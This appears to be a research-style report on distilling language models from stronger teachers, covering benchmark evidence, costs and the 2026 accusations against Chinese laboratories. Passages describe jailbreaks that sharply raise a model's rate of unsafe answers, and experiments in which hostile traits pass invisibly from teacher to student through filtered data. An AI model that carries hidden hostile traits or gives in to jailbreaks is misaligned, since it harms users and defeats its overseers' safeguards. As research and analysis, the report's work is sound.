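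The results of 2023 and 2025 both support the view that distillation works best on abilities for which the student already has most of the necessary knowledge and skills. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues tried to add knowledge to weak base models by training them on casual conversations, and failed. The 2025 projects trained strong base models on thousands of worked examples of one kind of task, and succeeded at that kind of task.

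### Size, data and the teacher's quality

Among R1's students, the Qwen models improved with every increase in size, especially on the harder tests. The base model's family also mattered. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, but better on the science questions.

A smaller student can make up some of the difference with more data. Guha and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-weight students on increasingly large datasets. The student trained on about 114,000 examples scored 29.3 on AIME 2024, the one trained on about a million scored 60.7, and the last, trained on 1.2 million, scored 69.0. The last student averaged 55.3 over twelve tests, compared with 24.0 for the model it started from and 42.9 for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size. Besides adding data, the team improved the choice of questions between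 versions and switched to another teacher for the final one.

Extra data may help a larger student less. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 of their examples instead of the selected 1,000, the AIME score rose from 50.0 to 53.3, a difference of one problem, and training took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. They estimated that the true difference was between 13 points worse and 20 points better, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra data helped. Selection had a larger visible effect, with 1,000 randomly picked examples giving a score of 36.7, compared with 50.0 for the selected ones.

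Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured these influences under much tighter control. Their starting point is a known regularity in ordinary pretraining:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. More data shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Once the first term is much larger than the second, a developer has to enlarge the model to make further progress.

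"Distillation Scaling Laws" describes experiments on students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. A student's error could be predicted from its own size, the number of tokens it trained on and its teacher's error. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on the teacher's error, so a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if they predict text equally well. Distillation gets a student to a given level sooner, but with enough data or computation, ordinary training does at least as well.

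These results are a reason to expect diminishing returns from each of the three quantities when the other two stay fixed. They can't be used to predict exactly what someone can achieve with text from an API, because these students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, and the researchers measured prediction error rather than the ability to solve problems.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

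Busbridge and colleagues also observed the capacity gap, in which a student of fixed size improves with its teacher at first, then levels off and eventually gets worse as the teacher keeps improving. They attribute it to a difference in the ability to learn, which depends only partly on size. A stronger teacher's probabilities follow patterns that the student cannot represent or cannot find in training, so the student falls further behind the teacher.

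Earlier researchers had met the same problem in smaller models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, distilled two versions of Google's BERT into students of similar size. The larger teacher scored 88.3 on a set of language tests and the smaller one 86.7, but with the standard method their students scored 80.8 and 81.3. The team's theoretical account splits the student's error into parts, leaving aside the error that comes from having limited data:

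student's error ≲ ε_T + ε_G

The first part, ε_T, is the teacher's own error and falls as the teacher gets stronger. The second, ε_G, is the student's error in copying the teacher and rises with the distance between them. The best teacher is the one with the smallest sum.

In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule of thumb that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many weights as the student. They derived it from models with fewer than 3 billion weights, and made each student by cutting parts out of its teacher. A test with larger models was consistent with the rule. A 3-billion-weight student scored 28.5 on a general knowledge test after learning from a 7-billion-weight Llama, and 26.8 after learning from a 13-billion-weight one.

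There are good reasons to doubt that the rule holds for text from an API. If it did, small developers would gain little from querying frontier models. The researchers say the concern may largely disappear when the student sees only the teacher's chosen words and not its probabilities. DeepSeek's smallest student scored 83.9 on MATH-500 even though its teacher was nearly 450 times its size. However, DeepSeek didn't try a smaller teacher, which might have worked better.

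Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) report the most direct test on text alone in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. They first repeated an earlier experiment on the capacity gap in mathematics and added the students' scores before distillation, which the earlier experiment had left out. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse. The earlier researchers had compared students only with one another after training, so they were in effect ranking them by how much distillation had harmed them.

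All these students were instruction-tuned Qwen models that could already do a lot of mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues also used such a model, but they had removed the questions it could already answer, which may be why their training helped. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not establish what caused the damage. Possible causes are forgetting, a mismatch in style, and teacher solutions that are worse than the student's original training data.

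The researchers then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were at least 30 points ahead of the students on average. One comparison used two teachers with 14 billion and 72 billion weights, and the other used two teachers that differed in the length of their reasoning. Distillation worked reliably on 11 tasks in the first comparison and 10 in the second. The smallest students did better with the weaker teacher, a sign of a capacity gap, on 8 of those 11 tasks and 2 of those 10. When one teacher was far better than the other at a task, its students were at least as good as the other's.

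The researchers conclude that the capacity gap exists but doesn't dominate in practice. Eight tasks out of eleven is a lot, though, and the advice to prefer a much stronger teacher rests mainly on two tasks, sorting words and closing brackets in the right order. The team ran most configurations once, with about 100 test questions per task. Their explanation of the stronger teacher's advantage is more persuasive. They attribute it to correct solutions to problems that the weaker teacher couldn't solve. On those two tasks, the stronger teacher had solved 1.3 to 1.8 times as many training problems as the weaker one, and most of the advantage vanished when the researchers limited both sets to problems that both teachers had solved.

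The capacity gap could also explain why QwQ-32B produced better 7-billion-weight students than R1 did in experiments by Guha and colleagues. But the two teachers also write differently. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), which compares a wider range of teachers, notes large differences in the length and detail of their traces. For example, OpenAI's open-weight models write concise traces, while R1's are more detailed. R1 was the better teacher in another comparison, where Muennighoff and colleagues got a better student by replacing the Gemini traces with R1's.

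### New problems, expert knowledge and long tasks

A high benchmark score can overstate how close a student is to its teacher, since the developer usually chooses training data with similar tests in mind. Problems published after training are a better check. R1 itself solved 79.8 per cent of AIME 2024 and about 75 per cent of a 2025 exam that came out after its training. In tests by Guha and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight model solved 51.3 per cent of the 2024 problems and 38.0 per cent of the 2025 ones, so it went from 64 per cent of its teacher's score to about half. Both exams are short and two different teams did the testing, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a drop this large suggests that the student's ability was less robust than R1's.

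Guha and colleagues set several tests aside until they had finished designing their training set. On one of them, a February 2025 mathematics tournament for high-school students, their student model's score rose from 2.0 to 42.7, which shows that it generalised to new problems of a familiar kind. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions from many fields, it scored 10.2, slightly below the 12.7 of the model it started from. Both scores are so low that they may mostly reflect guessing. Even so, training on more than a million reasoning traces brought no visible gain on these questions, much as training on a large collection of conversations had brought none on Natural Questions in 2023.

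Long tasks differ even more from these tests. A model that works as an agent may need to make hundreds of correct decisions in a row, so small differences in reliability compound. Suppose the teacher gets 99 per cent of steps right and the student 97 per cent, and that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Over 50 steps, the teacher succeeds 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and the student 22 per cent (0.97⁵⁰). Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, which reduces this effect, but a student may also be worse at noticing them.

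R1's traces were probably less useful for teaching students to do work that takes hours or days than for teaching them mathematics. DeepSeek's reasoning training roughly doubled the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.2 for its earlier model V3 to 79.8 for R1, but raised the score on a test of repairing real software only from 42.0 to 49.2. The published comparison of R1 with its students covers mathematics, science questions and programming contests, so it is weak evidence about how close a student can come to a current frontier model on longer work.

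### Do refusals and other safeguards transfer?

Providers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep these safeguards, so dangerous capabilities spread without them. Independent evidence on this is more limited than the evidence on mathematics.

Gudibande and colleagues found that some safety behaviour transfers. They gave their student models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and scored the answers automatically. The more ChatGPT data a student had trained on, the less toxic its answers were, because it had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Refusing is partly a matter of style, which those students learned best. But the test measures only offensive language, so a model could pass it and still help someone trying to misuse it.

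Whether a student is trained on any refusals depends on the data. The ShareGPT conversations came from ordinary users and included some refusals. A distiller who asks only for solutions to mathematics and programming problems will collect very few, and keeping only the answers that pass a test will remove those too. It is reasonable to expect a student trained this way to have weak safeguards unless its developer added them separately, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

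Some safeguards are also outside the teacher's weights. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the test questions when asked directly, and to 85.9 per cent when the testers used jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. The company's risk control system cut these rates to 8.5 and 4.3 per cent, mainly by blocking most of the jailbreak attempts. A student trained on R1's answers doesn't receive that system, and neither does anyone who downloads R1. DeepSeek advises developers who use open models in their services to add comparable controls.

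### Hidden traits

A student can also pick up tendencies that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any sequence that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the fine-tuning. In a more worrying version, the teacher had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. Its student, also trained only on filtered numbers, gave harmful or hostile answers to about one neutral question in ten.

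The effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same or nearly the same weights. Numbers generated by an OpenAI model did not pass the trait to a Qwen model. The researchers also proved a simplified version of the effect mathematically. If the teacher is a slightly adjusted copy of the student's starting point, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

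A Chinese developer that trains its own base model on Claude's or GPT's answers does not share a starting point with the teacher, so these hidden traits should not carry over. They are a more realistic concern when a developer uses one derivative of an open-weight model to teach another, or when a company trains a new version of its model on text from an earlier version. Filtering the text would not prevent this in either case. Traits visible in the text, such as ChatGPT's tone and frequent use of lists, pass even between unrelated models.

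## What does distillation save, and what must the distiller still pay for?

Training on a teacher model's answers saves a developer a great deal of money on data and research, but does little to reduce the cost of a strong base model. Anthropic's claim that competitors can use distillation to acquire capabilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them is therefore plausible for a single skill but misleading for a whole model.

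### What the teacher's answers replace

The most obvious saving is on demonstrations that people would otherwise have to write. Suppose a developer wants a million worked solutions to hard problems. If a specialist paid $50 an hour needs an hour for each, they cost $50 million. A teacher model priced at $20 per million tokens, using 10,000 tokens per solution, can write them for $200,000, or $800,000 if the developer requests four attempts at each problem and keeps the best. The wage and solution length are invented, but the teacher would still be cheaper with quite different numbers.

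Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that a million examples is a realistic size for a fine-tuning set. He adds that the prompts are now often harder to get than the answers.

Teacher outputs also replace some experiments. A leading developer entering a new field has to work out how to train the skill, often through many failed attempts, while a follower can start with examples of the finished behaviour. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an earlier Interconnects article, Lambert expects the largest gains where a developer lacks its own full training process for the skill. But distillers run failed experiments too, because the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

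Distillation can't save a lab more than the next-best source of data would cost. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if distillation became impossible, a Chinese data industry would meet the demand, and that the setback would be temporary and worst for the independent labs.

Finally, an API lets the distiller use somebody else's chips. Interconnects points out that a laboratory short of chips but not money has few other ways to get more computing power. The laboratory also pays only for what it uses. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which examines how far AI can progress without more computing power, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. For a company in that position, distillation is worth more than the dollars it saves.

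### How much reinforcement learning it can replace

The clearest published measurement is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an experiment on a student with 8 billion weights that had already trained on its teachers' answers. The report compares two ways of training it further, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming problems. It gives the compute used in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour.

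| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced higher scores on every test with a tenth of the computation. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the computation costs $3,600 instead of about $36,000. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the teacher's token-by-token feedback.

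The Qwen team also claims that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts at each problem, the student scored 90.0 and 83.3 per cent on two AIME exams both before and after reinforcement learning, but 93.3 and 86.7 per cent after distillation. This is thin evidence, because each gain amounts to one extra problem per exam.

The tenfold saving also depends on the teacher. Alibaba had already trained its flagship with reinforcement learning and could spread that cost over six smaller models. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities, so someone distilling Claude or GPT through an API without them can't count on the same saving. Someone with an open-weight teacher might get close to it.

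### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, the most famous number in the debate about cheap Chinese AI. This figure covers only the price of renting chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million, training on longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000.

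DeepSeek says in the same report that the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total has no entry for salaries or buying data. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's own R1 series, whose training was a separate expense.

Within those limits, the figure is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's size and amount of training text that the run should have taken about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions doubts about DeepSeek's numbers but credits the company's efficiency partly to better algorithms and architecture. For example, V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Distillation in post-training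 can explain almost none of the low total, because skipping V3's post-training altogether would have saved DeepSeek only another $10,000.

The NSA, CISA and FBI object to the $5.576 million figure for a different reason. Their September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, calls it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly acquired through distillation. The figure does leave out data, but most of the teachers the agencies list for V3 and R1, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, appeared after DeepSeek published it in December 2024. Those models could have contributed to later versions, but not to the training run that the figure covers. The objection is also hard to weigh without knowing roughly what such data costs.

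### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax provides a volume to start from, 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic did not publish the number of tokens. Interconnects assumes between 10,000 and 25,000 per exchange, which would make the campaigns several times larger than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. The cost in dollars at list price is

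cost = N · (a · Pᵢₙ + b · Pₒᵤₜ) / 1,000,000

where N is the number of exchanges, a and b are the tokens the customer sends and the teacher writes in each, and Pᵢₙ and Pₒᵤₜ are the prices per million tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5, the prices are $4 and $20, according to CloudZero's *Claude Opus 5 pricing*. Anthropic's own price page implies the same $4 for input. Since Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, the result is what such a campaign would cost now, and not what the three companies paid.

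If an exchange has 10,000 tokens and the teacher writes half of them, it costs 12 cents, so 16 million cost $1.92 million. The table shows how the total changes with both assumptions and includes a row for short questions and answers.

| Tokens per exchange | Teacher writes 20% | Teacher writes 50% | Teacher writes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0.23 million | $0.38 million | $0.64 million |
| 10,000 | $1.15 million | $1.92 million | $3.20 million |
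| 25,000 | $2.88 million | $4.80 million | $8.00 million |

Earlier Opus models cost $5 and $25, which would raise every entry in the table by 25%. Requests that can wait for batch processing cost half as much. Programming agents repeatedly send the same text, and Anthropic charges 5% of the input price for text it has stored from an earlier request. If 90% of the input were stored text, the $1.15 million in the table would fall to about $0.7 million. But a distiller may also have to pay for hidden reasoning that it never receives.

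The middle estimate of the data's cost, $1.92 million, is about a third of the published cost of V3's training run, and about 3 per cent of Llama 3.1's if its GPU hours also cost $2 each. *LLMs4All* (2025) repeats an estimate of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. But the data can cost more than a reinforcement learning stage. MiniMax's share of the alleged campaign, 13 million exchanges, comes to $1.56 million, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning for its earlier M1 model cost $0.53 million.

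The numbers are far smaller for DeepSeek. Anthropic attributes about 150,000 exchanges to it, which would cost $18,000 at 12 cents each and $75,000 under the most expensive assumption in the table. At 12 cents each, DeepSeek would have needed about 46 million exchanges to double V3's published bill of $5.6 million. It may have collected much more than Anthropic detected, and from other providers too, but buying distilled data probably didn't cost enough to overturn the published figure. The agencies have a better case if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to create equally good data itself, since that could include developing a model able to write it.

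### How shared subscriptions lower the price

Distillers may pay much less than list price. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, so heavier use lowers the cost per token. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* describes teams running many sessions at once. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists warning signs that fit this account, including subscriptions that run around the clock and new ones that quickly reach their maximum usage.

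Resellers offer similar discounts. Lawfare reports that Chinese users get access to Claude at 70 to 90 per cent below official prices. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found it on sale for as little as a tenth of the official price. At those discounts, the $1.92 million campaign would cost between $192,000 and $576,000.

Much of this market serves students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers, so a laboratory buying millions of exchanges may pay different prices. A laboratory that collects data this way must also replace banned accounts and check that the answers come from the advertised model.

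### The costs that remain

Pretraining is the largest expense that distillation doesn't remove. It took 96 per cent of V3's GPU hours. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion. By comparison, 16 million exchanges with a teacher, at 10,000 tokens each, would come to 0.16 trillion tokens, about 1 per cent of V3's total. A distiller can avoid the expense of pretraining only by starting with a base model that someone else has pretrained and released.

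Fine-tuning on the answers costs a small fraction of their list price. V3's pretraining used 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, one pass over 0.16 trillion tokens takes about 29,000 GPU hours and costs $58,000. Several passes, or very long texts, would cost more.

Anthropic argues that export controls on chips also restrict distillation, because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. But sending prompts requires hardly any chips, and fine-tuning on the answers needs relatively few. The argument is stronger for pretraining and reinforcement learning, where American restrictions can leave a Chinese developer short of chips however much money it has.

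In reinforcement learning, the student has to generate its own attempts, which Interconnects says accounts for most of the computing cost. Buying text from another model doesn't remove that cost, and using a top model as the grader could add to it. Anthropic's discount for stored text implies an input price of $10 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. At that price, reading one agent's 100,000-token record would cost $1, and reading a million of them would cost $1 million, not counting the grader's output. Lambert considers the strongest models too expensive for grading.

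Distillers still need engineers throughout. Lambert describes the first round of fine-tuning as the start of a long process in which developers generate and filter more data, then refine the model with extensive reinforcement learning. Developers also need test problems, working software environments and people who can tell why a training run failed.

The developer must also pay to run the finished model for users. Distillation lowers that cost only if the developer uses it to make a smaller model. Stored at one byte per weight, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight 80-gigabyte chips. A student with 8 billion weights takes up only 8 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one chip.

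### Cheap skills and expensive flagships

Distillation is cheap when the goal is a small model with selected skills. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The s1 project's fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 7 chip-hours, or $14 at DeepSeek's rental price. Both projects cost so little because Alibaba had already paid for the base model and given it away.

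Such models can be commercially useful. A factory doesn't need a model that can prove theorems to sort its fault reports, and Chinese government policy encourages distillation for industrial uses like this. Reuters concluded in the same investigation that distillation can preserve selected skills in systems that cost less to run, but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

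A near-frontier general model is a much larger undertaking. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, MiniMax-M1 has 456 billion, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 has 300 billion and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 has 235 billion. Their developers had to pretrain large base models, and a few million dollars' worth of Claude's answers would not have replaced that work. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of newer models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

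For a model of this kind, distillation can make the post-training data cheap and save months of research, but the project as a whole stays expensive. These savings may also be shrinking. Lambert argues that teacher data contributed more to the final result before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and he expects its share to keep falling.

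## Which laboratories are accused of distilling their rivals, and how strong is the evidence?

American companies and agencies have accused eight Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), StepFun, Xiaomi and SenseTime. There is fairly good evidence that people at several of them used American models through disguised accounts. The evidence that the developers trained on the models' answers is weaker, and there is hardly any public evidence of how much this training improved any released model.

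Each of these claims needs different evidence. A provider can often work out who runs an account from payment details, network addresses and the requests themselves. It usually can't see how the answers are used, so it has to infer training from the pattern of questions or from a later release. Only a model's developer could measure how much the model gained, by training it once with the answers and once without.

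### From DeepSeek's R1 to 16 million exchanges

OpenAI has suspected DeepSeek of distillation since R1 came out in January 2025. It opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, reports that some developers also accused DeepSeek of distilling Google's Gemini after it updated R1 later that year.

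OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked the source of the requests. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. These claims are evidence that DeepSeek employees accessed the models. Collecting outputs automatically is also consistent with training on them, but developers query rival models automatically to compare benchmark scores too, and Bloomberg's account of the memo includes nothing connecting particular answers to R1.

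Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts whose variety suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google attributed such campaigns in general to researchers and private companies around the world, but did not name any laboratory or country.

Others have nevertheless said that Google accused China. Yusuf Mahmood did so in written testimony to the House committee on China, citing the same report, and *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists Google among the companies that blamed Chinese firms in February. Google may have said more elsewhere, but its report doesn't support that claim.

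On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect the 16 million exchanges discussed earlier. It attributed roughly four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the metadata of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

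These are good grounds if Anthropic describes them correctly, but the company published its conclusions without the logs. Counting a laboratory's exchanges is also harder than identifying a few users. Anthropic found a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so anyone counting has to decide which exchanges came from the laboratory.

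The February announcement's best evidence of training is in its case against MiniMax. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was working on, and checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but they rarely move that much of their traffic in a day. Even so, Anthropic could observe only the requests, and it didn't name the model it believed MiniMax was training.

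### Alibaba, Kimi K3 and the joint advisory

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to a memo reported by ASIS International. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used thousands of fake accounts to collect more than 28 million responses from Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that Reuters saw the letter.

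On 16 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the company's own tests, only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better overall. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* also quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which let it switch quickly between ways of accessing them. Kratsios presented no evidence publicly, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted. The government may have intelligence it can't publish, but outsiders can't check the accusation without it.

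The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September is much more detailed. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, that MiniMax used several Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4.

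This is the most direct official statement that the answers went into training. But for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the teacher models and the skills taken from them without explaining how they know. The agencies may have intelligence from inside the companies, or may be relying largely on what American providers told them.

Some entries in the lists also look wrong. Besides the teachers that appeared too late for the original V3, the list for DeepSeek includes some that don't fit the agencies' own dates. The agencies place the collection between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The collection may have continued for longer than the agencies state. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, so using it as a teacher is hardly extraction. These problems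 don't disprove the accusation, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists loosely, so any single pairing of teacher and student warrants caution.

### The larger numbers of September

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic accused seven laboratories of distillation in a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also covers hacking, fraud and other misuse. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for four of them, totalling about 190 million exchanges.

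| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | more than 3.4 million | June and July |

The numbers have risen sharply since February. Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in the whole earlier campaign. Some of the rise may reflect better detection. The Alibaba figure and the one in the June letter both include May, so they can't be added together.

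The laboratories used their accounts very differently. Zhipu rotated 273 accounts that produced 770,609 exchanges in ten days, or about 280 per account per day. Moonshot used 5,380 accounts to send nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, which is fewer than six per account per day, so any one of its accounts viewed alone would have looked like an ordinary customer's.

Anthropic says these 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who believed they were using Kimi. Moonshot allegedly forwarded their requests to Claude, mostly to its Opus models, and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some customers who reached its models through outside programming tools. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the forwarded requests included a question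 about a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, sent by a Kimi user whom Anthropic considered probably affiliated with the Chinese military. It also reports that requests relayed through DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

Such traffic is stronger evidence of who used Claude than a shared payment method, because it contains text that people typed into another company's product. A reseller that advertised Kimi but secretly supplied Claude could produce similar traffic, so the attribution still depends on the rest of Anthropic's evidence.

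But forwarding a customer's request is distillation only if the laboratory also trains on the answer, which Anthropic says Moonshot did. The other laboratories' totals may also include exchanges that weren't used for training. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and to work on model architecture, and the American agencies accuse MiniMax of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. Engineers who use Claude to write software break Anthropic's ban on access from China, but they aren't necessarily collecting training data. The 190 million exchanges therefore can't all be assumed to be training examples.

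Anthropic is more specific than before about what the laboratories did with Claude's answers. It says that Alibaba used them for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, that Zhipu prepared them for its GLM models, and that SenseTime's training process included Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. It could hardly have learned this from the number or timing of requests. One plausible explanation is that the laboratories' engineers asked Claude for help with their training programs, which revealed what data the programs used. Such requests would be good evidence of training, and an auditor could check them fairly easily because they would be in Anthropic's records.

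SenseTime's alleged purchases show why account records may not identify a laboratory that distills a rival's model. A laboratory that buys finished transcripts from a vendor needs no account with the teacher model's provider, which may see only the vendor's account.

OpenAI followed on 30 September with a much smaller case. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described activity that began in early July and was "consistent with adversarial distillation". OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster", but it wasn't sure that all the activity was connected. It cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons", according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption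 bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

Like some of the campaigns that Google and Anthropic describe, this one targeted the models' hidden reasoning, which independent researchers have confirmed outsiders could at one time obtain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI gave no success rate and didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The number of requests is a tiny fraction of the totals Anthropic reports, but it could still have been harmful, because the s1 project improved a strong base model with only 1,000 well-chosen reasoning traces.

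The latest accusation comes from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published on 20 November. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the data. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the programming tool Cursor, to find out why American businesses adopt Chinese models. Such businesses would have little direct knowledge of how the models were trained. The committees also consulted American AI developers, received classified briefings and drew on the September advisory. Their report has a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence than the public part.

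### Could Kimi K3 have learned from Claude Fable 5?

The accusation that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable 5 is unusually easy to test, because it involves a single, very recent teacher model. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 37 days later, on 16 July. A temporary suspension of Fable 5 further shortened the time available to collect its answers.

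That is too short for Fable 5 to have shaped K3 from the start. DeepSeek needed nearly two months to pretrain V3, which has about a quarter as many weights as K3. Moonshot must have done most or all of K3's pretraining before Fable 5 came out, and probably much of its reinforcement learning too.

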